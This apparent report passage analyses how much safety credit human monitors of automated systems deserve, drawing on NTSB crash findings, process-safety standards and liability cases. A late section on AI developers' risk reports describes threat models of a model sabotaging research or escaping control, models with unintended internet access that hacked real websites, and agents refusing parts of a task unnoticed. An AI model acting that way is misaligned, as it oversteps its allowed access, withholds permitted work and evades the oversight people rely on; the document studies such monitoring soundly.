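She was also impaired. A hospital test about three and a half hours after the crash found 0.126 grams of alcohol per decilitre of blood serum. Pennsylvania's threshold of 0.08 applies to whole blood, which gives somewhat lower readings than serum, but her alcohol level had probably been falling for hours. Another test found cannabis. Ford had designed its camera system to detect distraction, not impairment. A better distraction warning might have done little for a drunk driver, because it relies on the driver to respond, unlike a system that blocks the automation from starting or slows the car by itself.

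The NTSB also found that at 45 mph the car's collision warning and automatic braking would have been more likely to alert the driver sooner or make the crash less severe. Ford offered a feature that adjusts the cruising speed to the posted limit, or to as much as 20 mph above it if the driver chooses, but BlueCruise worked without this feature. The NTSB gave the driver's impairment and distraction as the probable cause. Contributing factors included her speed and Ford's failure to integrate its speed control properly with the automation.

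### What the NTSB asked for

The NTSB concluded that Ford's monitoring did not effectively reduce distraction. In letters to the company and the government, the NTSB (2026) asked Ford to make new cars warn drivers when short distractions add up, detect whether a driver is looking at the road or at an object in front of it, and time the warnings to minimise how long drivers look away from the road. It also asked Ford to keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and to set tighter limits on speeding.

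It asked NHTSA to require similar monitoring in every new car with partial automation. It also asked the Department of Transportation to issue industry-wide guidelines, including maximum speeds for automation that reflect what the car can handle. None of these requests is binding.

The NTSB also recommends that new cars automatically notify their manufacturers of serious crashes, because Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the investigators. Its cars sent it data about speed and warnings, but not whether an airbag had gone off. A company that doesn't hear about its customers' crashes can't use them to foresee others. But Ford was already receiving a record of every distraction warning from a random selection of cars, so it could have studied how often drivers looked away without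 waiting for a crash.

### Rules in Europe and the United States

| Source | Legal force | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| EU law | Compulsory | A system in every new car that warns distracted drivers |
| UN Regulation No. 171 | Compulsory for approval where countries apply it | Monitoring of driver engagement, with escalating warnings, in cars with partial automation |
| Euro NCAP | Voluntary, but needed for a top rating | Detection of long glances, accumulated glances and phone use |
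| IIHS | Voluntary rating | Accurate tracking of eyes and head, detection of a phone-like object and resistance to tampering |
| US federal rules | None on driver monitoring | Nothing specific |

The EU's requirement has applied to new models since 2024 and to all new cars since July 2026, and it covers manual as well as automated driving. It is weaker than Euro NCAP's test in one respect, because it limits only the length of a single glance. The technical rules require a warning when a driver looks down for about 3.5 seconds at speeds above 50 km/h. A driver who behaved as the one in San Antonio did in the last five seconds before the crash would not trigger the warning.

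In the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, began rating the safeguards on partial automation in 2024. It rated 11 of the first 14 systems "poor". Its testers try to fool the safeguards, for example by attaching a weight to the steering wheel. The magazine Consumer Reports also rates these systems, and the NTSB notes that the two sometimes disagree about the same vehicle, as one would expect without an agreed standard.

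In 2020, the agency first recommended that NHTSA develop such a standard with SAE International, an engineering body. NHTSA told investigators in 2025 that SAE had shown little interest but that NHTSA could do the work alone. It has continued its research but has not yet issued a rule. One argument for caution is that a bad standard could lock in a flawed test or fill cars with warnings that drivers learn to ignore. But Europe already has working requirements that NHTSA could adapt.

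A US federal rule due to take effect in 2029 requires stronger automatic emergency braking, a safeguard that doesn't depend on the driver. The NTSB says the rule's performance requirements address crashes like these two. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, reports that NHTSA has proposed moving the deadline to September 2031 because the technology has progressed more slowly than expected. If the technology is progressing slowly, that is also a reason to monitor drivers better in the meantime.

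### Tesla's recall

NHTSA can still act against a particular product by treating weak monitoring as a safety defect. In December 2023, after a two-year investigation, Tesla recalled every car in the United States with Autopilot, its older partial automation system. Tesla accepted in its filing, as quoted by NHTSA, that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

The investigation covered roughly 1,000 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe (The Washington Times, 2024). This is good evidence that many drivers weren't attentive, but it doesn't show how many would have been attentive without Autopilot, because people also crash into obvious obstacles when they drive manually.

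Tesla delivered the remedy as a software update. According to Teslarati, it included more prominent visual alerts, a simpler way to switch the steering system on and off, extra checks when drivers used it away from controlled-access highways, and suspension for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 99%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

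In April 2024 NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened another into whether the remedy in Tesla's Autopilot recall had fixed the problem. ABC17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla's recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot* reports that part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and that drivers could easily reverse it. At least 20 updated cars had crashed. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that the agency also tested cars with the cabin camera covered and found that the update made no difference to when the warnings began.

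These findings are concerning but do not prove that the remedy failed. Twenty crashes among two million cars are hard to interpret without data on how far the cars had driven with Autopilot on and how often they had crashed before the remedy. The camera test is more informative, because it suggests that a driver could defeat any camera-based improvement by covering the lens. Drivers can also avoid stricter supervision when the settings are optional, and those who overtrust the automation are probably among the least likely to choose it.

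### Whether warnings change behaviour

Field studies have mostly found that partial automation makes drivers less attentive. The NTSB cites several in which drivers used phones or screens more, or looked away from the road for longer, when the automation was on. In one, drivers did considerably more unrelated tasks with a newer system than with an older one from the same manufacturer. The newer system could steer for longer without interruption. Systems that steer better may therefore need better driver monitoring just to keep drivers as attentive as before.

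Mueller and colleagues (2025) studied people who drove a Tesla for a month. Every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at motorway speed, the car gave drivers an initial warning to put their hands on the wheel. They usually responded within seconds by nudging it. After the first week, the number of warnings that escalated to a more urgent stage fell by 64%.

Over the month, the drivers also spent more of the time around each warning looking away, doing other things or keeping both hands off the wheel. They had learned to nudge the wheel when the car required it, but not necessarily to watch the road. The study followed only 14 people and tested a system that relied on steering torque. Drivers might form better habits with a camera, although the San Antonio driver, who had one, still returned to his screen within seconds of a warning.

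As well as counting escalated warnings, a carmaker should measure how long its drivers look at the road between warnings, and whether they slow down or change lanes when something appears ahead. If it counted only escalated warnings, it would conclude that its drivers were improving.

Another approach is to give the driver something to do. The NTSB describes research in which cars shared the steering with the driver and kept less precisely to the centre of the lane, and drivers stayed more engaged. This resembles handing some of the work back to an operator, and it doesn't rely on detecting inattention after it has begun. But it works only if drivers keep their hands on the wheel, so a company would have to give up hands-free driving, a major selling point.

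### Objections to watching the watchers

Many people dislike having a camera pointed at their face for hours, particularly in their own car. The objection is reasonable, because footage collected for safety can end up with an insurer, an employer or an opposing lawyer. But a car can warn its driver without sending or even storing the footage. EU law requires distraction warning systems to process data inside the car, keep only what they need to give warnings, and give third parties no access. A company could go further and let drivers decline the camera if they also give up the automation.

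Deleting gaze data conflicts with the needs of accident investigators, who would not know about the San Antonio driver's glances if the car had deleted them. Ford compromised by saving a single picture and a few seconds of gaze data around a crash. The NTSB's proposed rules would likewise require recording of events such as warnings and system faults, but not continuous video. An employee paid to guard the public from a two-tonne test vehicle can reasonably expect more scrutiny than a private motorist while supervising the vehicle, but not during breaks.

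People also cheat these checks. Drivers have hung weights on steering wheels, and an inquiry into a 1986 train collision that killed 23 people at Hinton, Canada, found that crews commonly held the dead man's pedal down with a worn-out brake shoe. Some conclude that monitoring operators is pointless because anyone determined can get round it.

Attention checks are useful even if operators can cheat them, because most lapses are unplanned. A driver whose mind has wandered has not prepared a weight to hang on the steering wheel to imitate a hand. Combining sensors also helps, because the weight won't fool a camera pointed at the driver. Widespread cheating can be a sign that a check is badly designed. If half the crews on a railway use a brake shoe to wedge down the pedal that is meant to show they are alert, the pedal is probably tiring to hold or badly placed, and the railway should fix it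 as well as ban the wedging.

The objection to monitoring most relevant to an organisation's duty is that the organisation can use it to discipline staff without changing the task. A company could install cameras, record that an operator looked away 40 times during a 12-hour night shift, dismiss her and put someone else on the same shift. This would do nothing about the cause of her lapses. The cameras would then make the duty easier to evade, because the company could blame an operator for every accident.

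There is a good argument against using monitoring data only to discipline operators, but without any data a company can't tell whether the shift or the operator is the problem. It can reduce the risk of misuse by deciding in advance what the records are for. In American aviation, airlines analyse flight recordings to find risky patterns, and under approved programmes the regulator generally can't use the data to punish pilots unless they broke the law or acted deliberately. An employer could similarly discipline someone for covering the camera or streaming a film, but treat ordinary lapses as information about the job. If nine of its 12 operators miss the same planted fault at four in the morning, it should examine the display and the length of the shift before the operators' conduct.

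## How a safety case counts on a human monitor

Monitoring records only become available once a system is in use, so they can't inform the decision to switch it on. In many industries, engineers support that decision with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. If the argument relies on a person to catch the system's errors, the engineers have to assume how many that person will catch.

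The credit given to a monitor is the share of dangerous errors that the safety case assumes they will catch in time to prevent harm. A monitor with a credit of 90% lets one error in ten through, so engineers would say that this person reduces the risk tenfold:

risk reduction = 1 ÷ (1 − credit)

To catch an error, an operator must notice it and act in time to correct it. A safety case can't count on an operator who sees a tank overfilling but can't reach the valve soon enough to stop it.

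### The tenfold limit

Chemical engineers often use layer-of-protection analysis, in which they estimate how often something could start an accident, then multiply by the chance that each safeguard fails. If a tank's level controller sticks once in ten years, the operator fails to act on the alarm one time in ten, and there is no other safeguard, the tank will overflow about once in 100 years.

Safety cases usually assume that an operator's response to an alarm will fail one time in ten. HSE describes this rate as typical for a well-designed system, and says that one in 100 may be achievable at best, where a company takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training and keeps reviewing them. Under guidance from the standards body IEC (2003) on IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for automatic safety systems, a company may claim up to a tenfold risk reduction from an operator's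 response to an alarm without applying the standard. To claim more, it must apply the standard to the whole chain, from the sensor and the alarm to the operator and the valve. IEC has since revised the standard, but HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, updated in 2020, keeps the tenfold limit, as does EEMUA's *Safety Related Alarm*.

Even a tenfold reduction has to be earned. Bridges (2017), in *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, complains that some companies claim it just because they have a written procedure and a training programme. The main conditions are:

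- **Time.** Bridges, a process safety consultant, wants operators to have more than five minutes if they can deal with the problem from the control room, and more than ten if they must go out into the plant. That allowance should be no more than half the time it takes for the problem to become dangerous.
- **A clear signal.** HSE's advice for the most important alarms is that they should look different from all others, stay on view while active and have one simple written response that never varies.
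- **Training.** IEC expects the company to document the response and train operators in it. Bridges adds regular drills, because an operator often has no time to look up a procedure.
- **Independence.** The alarm needs its own sensor, so that the fault that starts the accident can't also silence the warning. Nor may the company count on an operator to correct their own mistake, since whatever caused it, such as fatigue or distraction, may still be present.

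The time condition alone rules out using this figure for a driver. Bridges cites estimates from 1983 that a nuclear operator has a 90% chance of diagnosing a problem correctly within 10 minutes and 99% within 40. An attentive driver in Tempe would have had two to four seconds. Braking for a pedestrian takes much less thought than diagnosing a reactor fault, but a carmaker still can't apply a refinery's 90% to a driver. The refinery figure also assumes that an alarm has alerted the operator, whereas Uber's operator had to notice the pedestrian unaided.

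Equipment also limits the credit. In the example calculations in *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)*, the hardware of an ordinary control system contributes a 4.5% chance of failure. To keep the total below 10%, the operator must respond correctly about 94% of the time. Even with a perfect operator, a 99% credit would be impossible with this hardware or with the paper's better hardware, which contributes 2.4%.

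Bridges also offers a way to estimate how often an operator will fail. It starts from an error rate of 0.08%, for a task that someone practises several times a day in good conditions, and multiplies it by a factor for each thing that makes the task harder. In his example, the operator is slightly tired (×2), the site has no standard rules for spoken communication (×3) and the operator practises the response only twice a year (about ×16.5):

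0.0008 × 2 × 3 × 16.5 ≈ 7.9%

This is just under 10%, so the company may claim the tenfold reduction. But Bridges has another factor, of five, for a very simple or boring task that demands full attention for more than 45 minutes, and watching a reliable machine fits that description well. Applying this factor would raise the estimate to about 40%, and under the method, no credit is given for anyone who fails more than 10% of the time.

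### A worked example

The following figures are illustrative. An automated system makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours. Its monitor is paying attention 70% of the time and catches 95% of the errors that occur while they are attending. If errors are no more likely when the monitor's mind is elsewhere:

credit = 0.70 × 0.95 = 66.5%

share missed = 33.5%

time between uncaught errors = 10,000 ÷ 0.335 ≈ 30,000 hours

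If the safety case had assumed a 99% catch rate for the same machine, the result would have been one uncaught error every 1,000,000 hours. A company that runs 100 such systems for 3,000 hours a year each would then expect about one uncaught error every three years instead of ten a year.

The example also shows that keeping the monitor attentive for more of the time would help more than improving detection. Training the monitor to catch every error while attending would lengthen the interval only to about 33,000 hours, while raising the time spent attending from 70% to 90% would lengthen it to about 69,000. The monitor would have to attend almost 95% of the time to justify the tenfold credit.

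The assumption about timing could be wrong in either direction. A driver may watch more closely in heavy traffic, where the automation is more likely to err, which would make the real figure better. But a night shift in thick fog could impair the sensors and the operator at the same time, which would make it worse.

### When two monitors miss the same error

The obvious response is to add a second monitor. If the two are equally good and miss errors independently, both will miss about 11% of errors (0.335 × 0.335), and an error will get past them about every 89,000 hours.

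They are unlikely to be independent, because they share a shift, a machine and a screen. Engineers who study nuclear plants usually allow for this with formulas from the THERP handbook (NUREG/CR-1278), a 1983 guide to estimating human error. If k is the chance that the second person would miss an error on their own, and a is the degree of dependence between the two, then:

chance that the second misses what the first missed = a + (1 − a) × k

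The handbook has five levels of dependence. At the high level, a is one half, so the formula becomes (1 + k) ÷ 2. In the example, the second monitor would miss 67% of the errors that got past the first.

| Dependence | a | Both miss | Time between uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 11% | 89,000 hours |
| Low | 5% | 12% | 81,000 hours |
| Moderate | 14% | 14% | 69,000 hours |
| High | 50% | 22% | 45,000 hours |
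| Complete | 100% | 33.5% | 30,000 hours |

With high dependence, the company pays two people and gets one and a half times the interval that one provides, instead of three times.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, note that the handbook gave no documented basis for the values of a and recommended revising them when data became available. More than 40 years later, analysts still use them unchanged. To begin updating them, Yang and Park used data from students who ran a simulated nuclear plant, and estimated degrees of dependence from 20% to 100% for eight pairs of actions. Each estimate rests on only one or two trials in which both actions failed, and the same person performed both, so the results don't show how often two monitors miss the same thing. But they do suggest that one fixed value can't suit every case.

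Companies often assume independence without checking. In 2005 a petrol tank at Buncefield in England overflowed and the vapour exploded. Operators of similar sites then sent the regulator risk studies of their own tanks. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined seven of these studies in detail. Some divided a human task into steps and multiplied the error rates as if the steps were unrelated, which could make an accident look unrealistically rare.

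One site had two safeguards against overfilling its tanks when ships delivered kerosene or ethanol. Staff watched the level gauges and would shut down the transfer if a tank got too full. An alarm alerted operators at the jetty, who would contact the ship and the staff on site to stop the pumps and close the valves. The alarm's wiring was independent of the gauges, but both safeguards could depend on the same few people being free to act.

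### What assessors ask for

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products, requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it. It is mainly for systems that run without human supervision, so it offers little help to a company that relies on a test driver. Three other documents cover test drivers directly: SAE J3018, on road tests of prototypes; a best-practice guide from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group; and PAS 1884, a British guide published by BSI. They concentrate on how companies select, train and supervise test drivers, rather than on what share of the car's errors a driver must catch. Uber's training and phone ban would have partly met such expectations, but its rare checks on operators would not have.

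American nuclear regulation comes closer to measuring how well the human monitor performs. NUREG-0711, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide to reviewing the human side of plant design, calls for testing the whole control room, including people, procedures and screens, before it goes into service. Crews respond to realistic events on a simulator, and assessors compare the results with criteria set in advance. However, a crew in a simulator knows that something is about to go wrong, so the test is a better measure of how well the crew handles an emergency than of whether it would notice one at the end of a quiet night.

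The aircraft rule 14 CFR 25.1302 requires cockpit equipment, as far as practicable, to help pilots manage the errors that designers can reasonably expect them to make in service. The rule applies to qualified, trained crews, so a manufacturer can't defend a design by arguing that a good pilot would not have made the mistake. It excludes malicious acts and errors of manual flying skill, and it does not specify what share of errors must be caught.

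Bridges prefers to measure directly, through drills. At a chemical plant with 20 operators and 130 alarms that need a human response, testing every operator on every alarm once a year would take 2,600 drills. Many in the chemical industry think this would take too long, but at one American nuclear plant, each operator spends about 60 hours a year, or 3% of their working time, demonstrating responses to critical alarms.

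The number of drills a company needs depends on the credit it wants to claim. Operators who caught only 90% of problems would pass 29 drills in a row less than 5% of the time, so 29 straight successes are reasonable evidence for a 90% credit. The same confidence in a 99% credit requires 299 straight successes. Few sites could collect that much evidence for every alarm, which is a good practical reason for the tenfold limit. Announced drills measure what people do once they know there is a problem, so a company has to plant test items in ordinary work to include lapses of attention.

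A measured catch rate can also go out of date. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes a study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. After clinics introduced AI to help find precancerous growths, doctors working without it found them in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, so lost skill may not be the only cause. American nuclear rules already allow for skill loss. A reactor operator who works fewer than seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts in a quarter must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming the role.

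Gan and Gan also model an organisation whose staff work alongside an automated checker. In their invented example, the staff and the best checker together detect 99.3% of errors, but the organisation then sees no reason to pay for practice, and the staff detect only 21.5% when the checker fails. With a less informative checker, they detect 86.8% together, and the staff detect 75% when it fails. A common mistake in safety cases is to judge backup staff by how well they and the checker perform together. If the staff are a backup, the company should test them with the checker switched off.

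### What AI developers report

AI developers now publish documents that resemble safety cases. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 considers, among other dangers, that a model might deliberately sabotage research or escape the company's control. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic divides the risk of such behaviour into its probability, the harm it would cause and the share of that harm that would go unmitigated. That last share corresponds to the share of errors a monitor misses. But Anthropic rates it in words such as "low" and "somewhat low" rather than as a number, so it can't be used in the calculation above.

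Part of the reasoning is that a misbehaving model would probably try more than once, that some attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors its models, and that the company would detect at least one and respond. The calculation resembles the one for reviewing videos of operators. If the company reviews a proportion s of the model's sessions and recognises a proportion d of the harmful ones it reviews, then over n attempts:

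chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − s × d)ⁿ

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company reviews 1% of sessions and recognises half of the harmful ones it reviews. It has a 0.5% chance of catching any single attempt, but its chance of catching at least one is 39% over 100 attempts and 99% over 1,000. The argument is therefore sound for a model that makes many clumsy attempts, but weak for harm that needs only one. It also assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of being caught. If the model hides every attempt in the same way, a reviewer who misses one will probably miss the others, just as two monitors can miss the same things.

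Recent incidents show why the share of activity under review matters as much as the reviewer's skill. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi notes that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 runs of one test, and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only in a later review, prompted by events at OpenAI.

In another case, a setting turned off both the blocking and the logging of dangerous biological content in conversations with contractors. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that the gap lasted eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that flagged conversations never reached any review. Anthropic later had an AI model search the transcripts, and it marked 1,197 as high risk, none of which any human reviewer could have caught at the time.

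Human review does find problems, but it can find them too late. Webull carried a report that Claude agents had refused parts of a task without their operators noticing, and that a manual review discovered this three days later. Whether that is soon enough depends on how quickly harm would follow. A three-day delay may leave time to correct a research project, but not to stop an agent from deleting a database.

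Anthropic also relies on human review, and says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that certain high-risk training environments will stay paused until they can be manually reviewed. Pausing them is sensible, but a completed review shows only that someone has examined the environment. To know how much safer the environment has become, Anthropic would need to know what share of serious flaws its reviewers find, which it could perhaps measure by planting some.

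In the company's separate test of approval requests, paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, which reduces risk by a factor of about 1.2. The company's own researchers would probably do better, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a human reviewer reduces risk tenfold.

Outsiders can make such documents more reliable. The research group METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 and found that a staff survey about the use of AI models provided little evidence for the report's conclusion on automated research, partly because the sample was small. Anthropic corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) three days after publication to say that testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system. That difference would matter to a process engineer, because credit for an alarm depends on everything between the sensor and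 the valve. METR also reviewed Anthropic's pilot report, according to Anthropic (2025). By contrast, Zvi writes that the trust with the power to request an external review of the August 2026 report had not done so.

### Are the figures too uncertain to use?

A sceptic could say that all these numbers are guesses. A figure as round as one in ten suggests an estimate, and the dependence formulas have no documented basis. HSE warns that methods for estimating human reliability need experts to apply them and are subject to user error. Only one of the seven fuel-storage studies tested how its answer would change if an assumption were wrong, and it varied only one assumption. A company could also work backwards, choosing whichever multipliers bring an operator's failure rate just below 10%. The result would look scientific and be harder to challenge than an admission that the rate is unknown.

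This objection is a strong reason not to treat 7.9% as a measurement, but a much weaker reason to leave the number out. A company that puts one person in charge of a dangerous machine and calls the arrangement safe has assumed that the person will catch enough errors, even if nobody writes the assumption down. The company also needs an estimate to compare the cost of a second observer with the benefit.

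Rough figures are often good enough. Suppose the company in the worked example will accept one uncaught error in 100,000 hours. Its monitor must then catch 90% of errors. Nobody knows exactly how often the monitor pays attention, but suppose it is between 50% and 90% of the time. There would then be one uncaught error every 19,000 to 69,000 hours. Even the best case falls short of the target, so the company needs another safeguard whatever the exact figure is. Most of the fuel-storage studies, despite their flaws, similarly recommended highly reliable systems to prevent overfilling. Chambers and colleagues thought this a good position, given the problems with the calculations.

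If the range includes the target, the company can measure how its monitors perform or assume the worse end of the range. Nuclear analysts do something similar when they set a minimum for the probability that several human actions all fail, even if multiplying the individual probabilities gives a smaller number. The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, has also compared the methods for estimating human error with a written list of good practices, which makes it harder for an analyst to pick a convenient one.

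A company can measure how often its reviewers catch familiar kinds of dangerous commands, but it cannot measure how often they would catch a form of sabotage that nobody has thought of. For cases like this, it should assume that the reviewers would catch nothing and ask whether the system would still be safe enough to run.

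## Dividing responsibility after an accident

On 27 July 2023 a judge in London fined two organisations a total of £14 million over a tram crash. A jury had already acquitted the driver. The next day, in Phoenix, the operator of Uber's test car pleaded guilty to a crime over the death in Tempe. Prosecutors had declined to charge Uber over the same death.

The outcomes look inconsistent partly because "who was responsible?" can mean several things. Four questions are easy to confuse.

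| Question | Who usually answers it | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| What caused the accident? | Accident investigators | Which events and conditions led to the harm |
| Who was negligent? | A civil court | Whether someone probably took less than reasonable care |
| Who is criminally guilty? | A criminal court | Whether someone committed a defined offence, beyond reasonable doubt |
| What should change? | Investigators, regulators and the organisation | Which measures would prevent similar harm at an acceptable cost |

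Suppose a tank overflows because an operator misses a warning light with a dim bulb. Her failure to notice the light was a cause of the overflow, but she was not negligent if a careful operator would have missed it too. In that case, perhaps nobody committed a crime, but the bulb should still be replaced with a brighter one.

The causes of an accident don't divide neatly into shares. A more observant operator would have prevented the whole overflow, and so would a brighter bulb. A jury that assigns 67% of the fault to one party and 33% to another is comparing their conduct, not measuring how much of the accident each could have prevented.

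### The prosecution after Tempe

Prosecutors dealt with Uber first. The case went to Yavapai County because Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had once worked with Uber on a public safety campaign. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. According to the law firm Jones Day (2019), her office did not explain why. Fortune (2019) reported that she also said the police should investigate the operator further. Uber had already settled with the victim's family, so no jury decided whether it owed them damages for negligence.

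Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports her lawyers' claim that she had been looking at a work messaging program on a company phone on her knee, while the television show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. The NTSB's account was different, and because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided between them. If her lawyers were right, her work distracted her, which would increase Uber's share of the responsibility for the crash.

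Uber had given the operator two jobs: watching the road and taking the notes that a colleague used to take. The prosecutor told the court that she had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. That was clearly the more important job, but her plea settled only whether she had committed an offence. It does not rule out serious failings at Uber.

### The Croydon tram crash

The Croydon tram case tests whether an organisation must plan for predictable human error. It provides no evidence about automation complacency, because the driver controlled the tram by hand.

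Early on 9 November 2016, a tram in Croydon entered a sharp bend at three times the permitted speed and overturned. Seven passengers died and 19 were seriously injured. Only one of the 69 people on board was unhurt. Prosecutors charged the driver with failing to take reasonable care, and a jury cleared him on 19 June 2023 after deliberating for less than two hours, according to BBC News' *Croydon tram crash*.

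*Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Fraser* (2023) explains why the driver's error was understandable. Experts for both sides agreed that he had most likely become disoriented in the tunnel before the bend. It was dark and raining, many of the tunnel lights had failed, and there were no signs. Drivers had learned to use gaps in the tunnel as a cue to start braking, but they could not see the gaps in the dark. The speedometer also showed about 10 km/h less than the true speed. By the end of the trial, there was little credible evidence for an early theory that the driver had fallen asleep. He may not have had an attention failure by this report's definition, because it is doubtful that he could have noticed where he was.

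Transport for London (TfL), which owned the track and tunnel, and Tram Operations Limited (TOL), which employed the drivers, had pleaded guilty under section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work Act. Neither had properly assessed the risk of a high-speed derailment. In 2007, an engineer had warned that drivers might become disoriented in the tunnel and had asked for more signs. Nine days before the crash, another tram took the same bend so fast that its wheels lifted. An injured passenger emailed TfL that day. TfL passed the email to TOL, which only asked her for more details.

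That tram's driver had not reported the incident, although the rules required it. Fraser thought the driver might have feared disciplinary action, as other drivers did. A company that punishes people for admitting mistakes can easily lose the information it needs to prevent further mistakes.

TOL argued that so many journeys without a derailment showed that the risk was low. Fraser replied that the right combination of circumstances had simply not occurred before. The arithmetic supports him. If the yearly chance of a derailment is r and does not change, then:

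chance of 16 years without one = (1 − r)¹⁶

If the yearly risk of derailment, r, were 17%, or about one derailment every six years, there would still be about a 5% chance of sixteen years without one. Sixteen such years therefore cannot rule out a risk that high, and the incident nine days earlier was a much more direct warning.

TOL's head of safety also believed that the company should not identify improvements to the tunnel, because TfL controlled it. Fraser called this attitude unacceptable, since TOL's contract required it to report on safety to TfL. The same reasoning could apply to an employer whose staff use another company's AI agent. The employer may be unable to redesign the agent's approval requests, but it can tell the vendor if staff are not reading them.

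Fraser fined TfL £10 million and TOL £4 million, after reducing each fine by a third for the guilty pleas. TfL's fine was larger because its turnover was much larger, not because it was more to blame. He accepted that the public might pay through taxes or fares, but thought that substantial fines would deter other organisations.

### Why the two outcomes differ

The law is part of the explanation. The British companies committed a crime by exposing passengers to risk, and prosecutors did not have to prove that either company had caused the deaths. American workplace safety law protects only employees in this way, so Arizona's prosecutors had no equally simple charge to bring on behalf of a pedestrian. Uber's failings might well have been a crime in Britain even if nobody had died.

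Another difference is that the tram driver lost his bearings while trying to do his job, whereas Uber's operator, according to the NTSB, repeatedly chose to look at a phone. If the tram driver had been watching a television show, a jury could have convicted him and the judge could still have fined both companies.

Safety improvements could begin before either court reached a decision. British accident investigators published their recommendations in December 2017, more than five years before the fines, according to the Office of Rail and Road's *Sandilands tram incident*. The regulator's press release, *TfL fined £10m and TOL fined £4m for Croydon tram crash failings* (2023), lists the changes since the crash, including more signs, better management of drivers' attentiveness and systems that stop trams from speeding around tight bends. These speed-control systems work even when the driver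 has lost track of where the tram is.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home from work in Florida with Autopilot on. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, he was talking to an airline when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was severely injured.

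The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out the pre-trial evidence. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Chevrolet, but it did not brake or sound an alert. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before the collision, giving only a visual alert. McGee would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at that speed.

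McGee admitted his part immediately, telling the emergency operator, "I wasn't looking." He later testified that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash, and that he had known it was his job to watch for stop signs. But he had also believed that the car would stop for a parked vehicle.

Tesla's system had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for the driver's inattention in three months, many less than ten minutes apart. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and turning Autopilot on again. On the day of the crash he had already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla therefore had far more data about this driver than Uber had about its operator, although it may have stored these records without anyone reading them.

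The victims' side argued that the car's design was defective because it let drivers use Autopilot on roads that the manual said were unsuitable for it, did too little to keep drivers attentive, and did not brake for hazards outside the car's lane. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% at fault and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, which made Tesla's share:

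0.33 × $129 million ≈ $42.6 million

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. McGee had settled separately. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, which does not appear to have ruled yet.

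The verdict does not quite settle whether Tesla was negligent. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise group that supports the appeal, points out that the trial concerned strict liability, which depends on whether a product was defective rather than whether its maker was careless. In practice the two questions overlap, because one of Florida's tests for a defect is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

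### The case for Tesla

When Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, it argued that McGee alone caused the crash. He was speeding in the dark with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and he was looking at the floor. Tesla said that no car sold anywhere in 2019 would have stopped in those circumstances. It had repeatedly warned drivers to pay attention, and McGee had neither read nor followed the warnings.

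The company also objected that the verdict punished it for leaving out features that were not standard. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with three other business groups, develops this point. Florida law judges a product by the technology of its time, and in 2019 few cars had cameras that monitored the driver, limits on where automation would work, or automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. Such braking could also have made cars stop for hazards that weren't there, risking rear-end collisions. Jurors who have since grown used to a feature may think its absence was always unreasonable.

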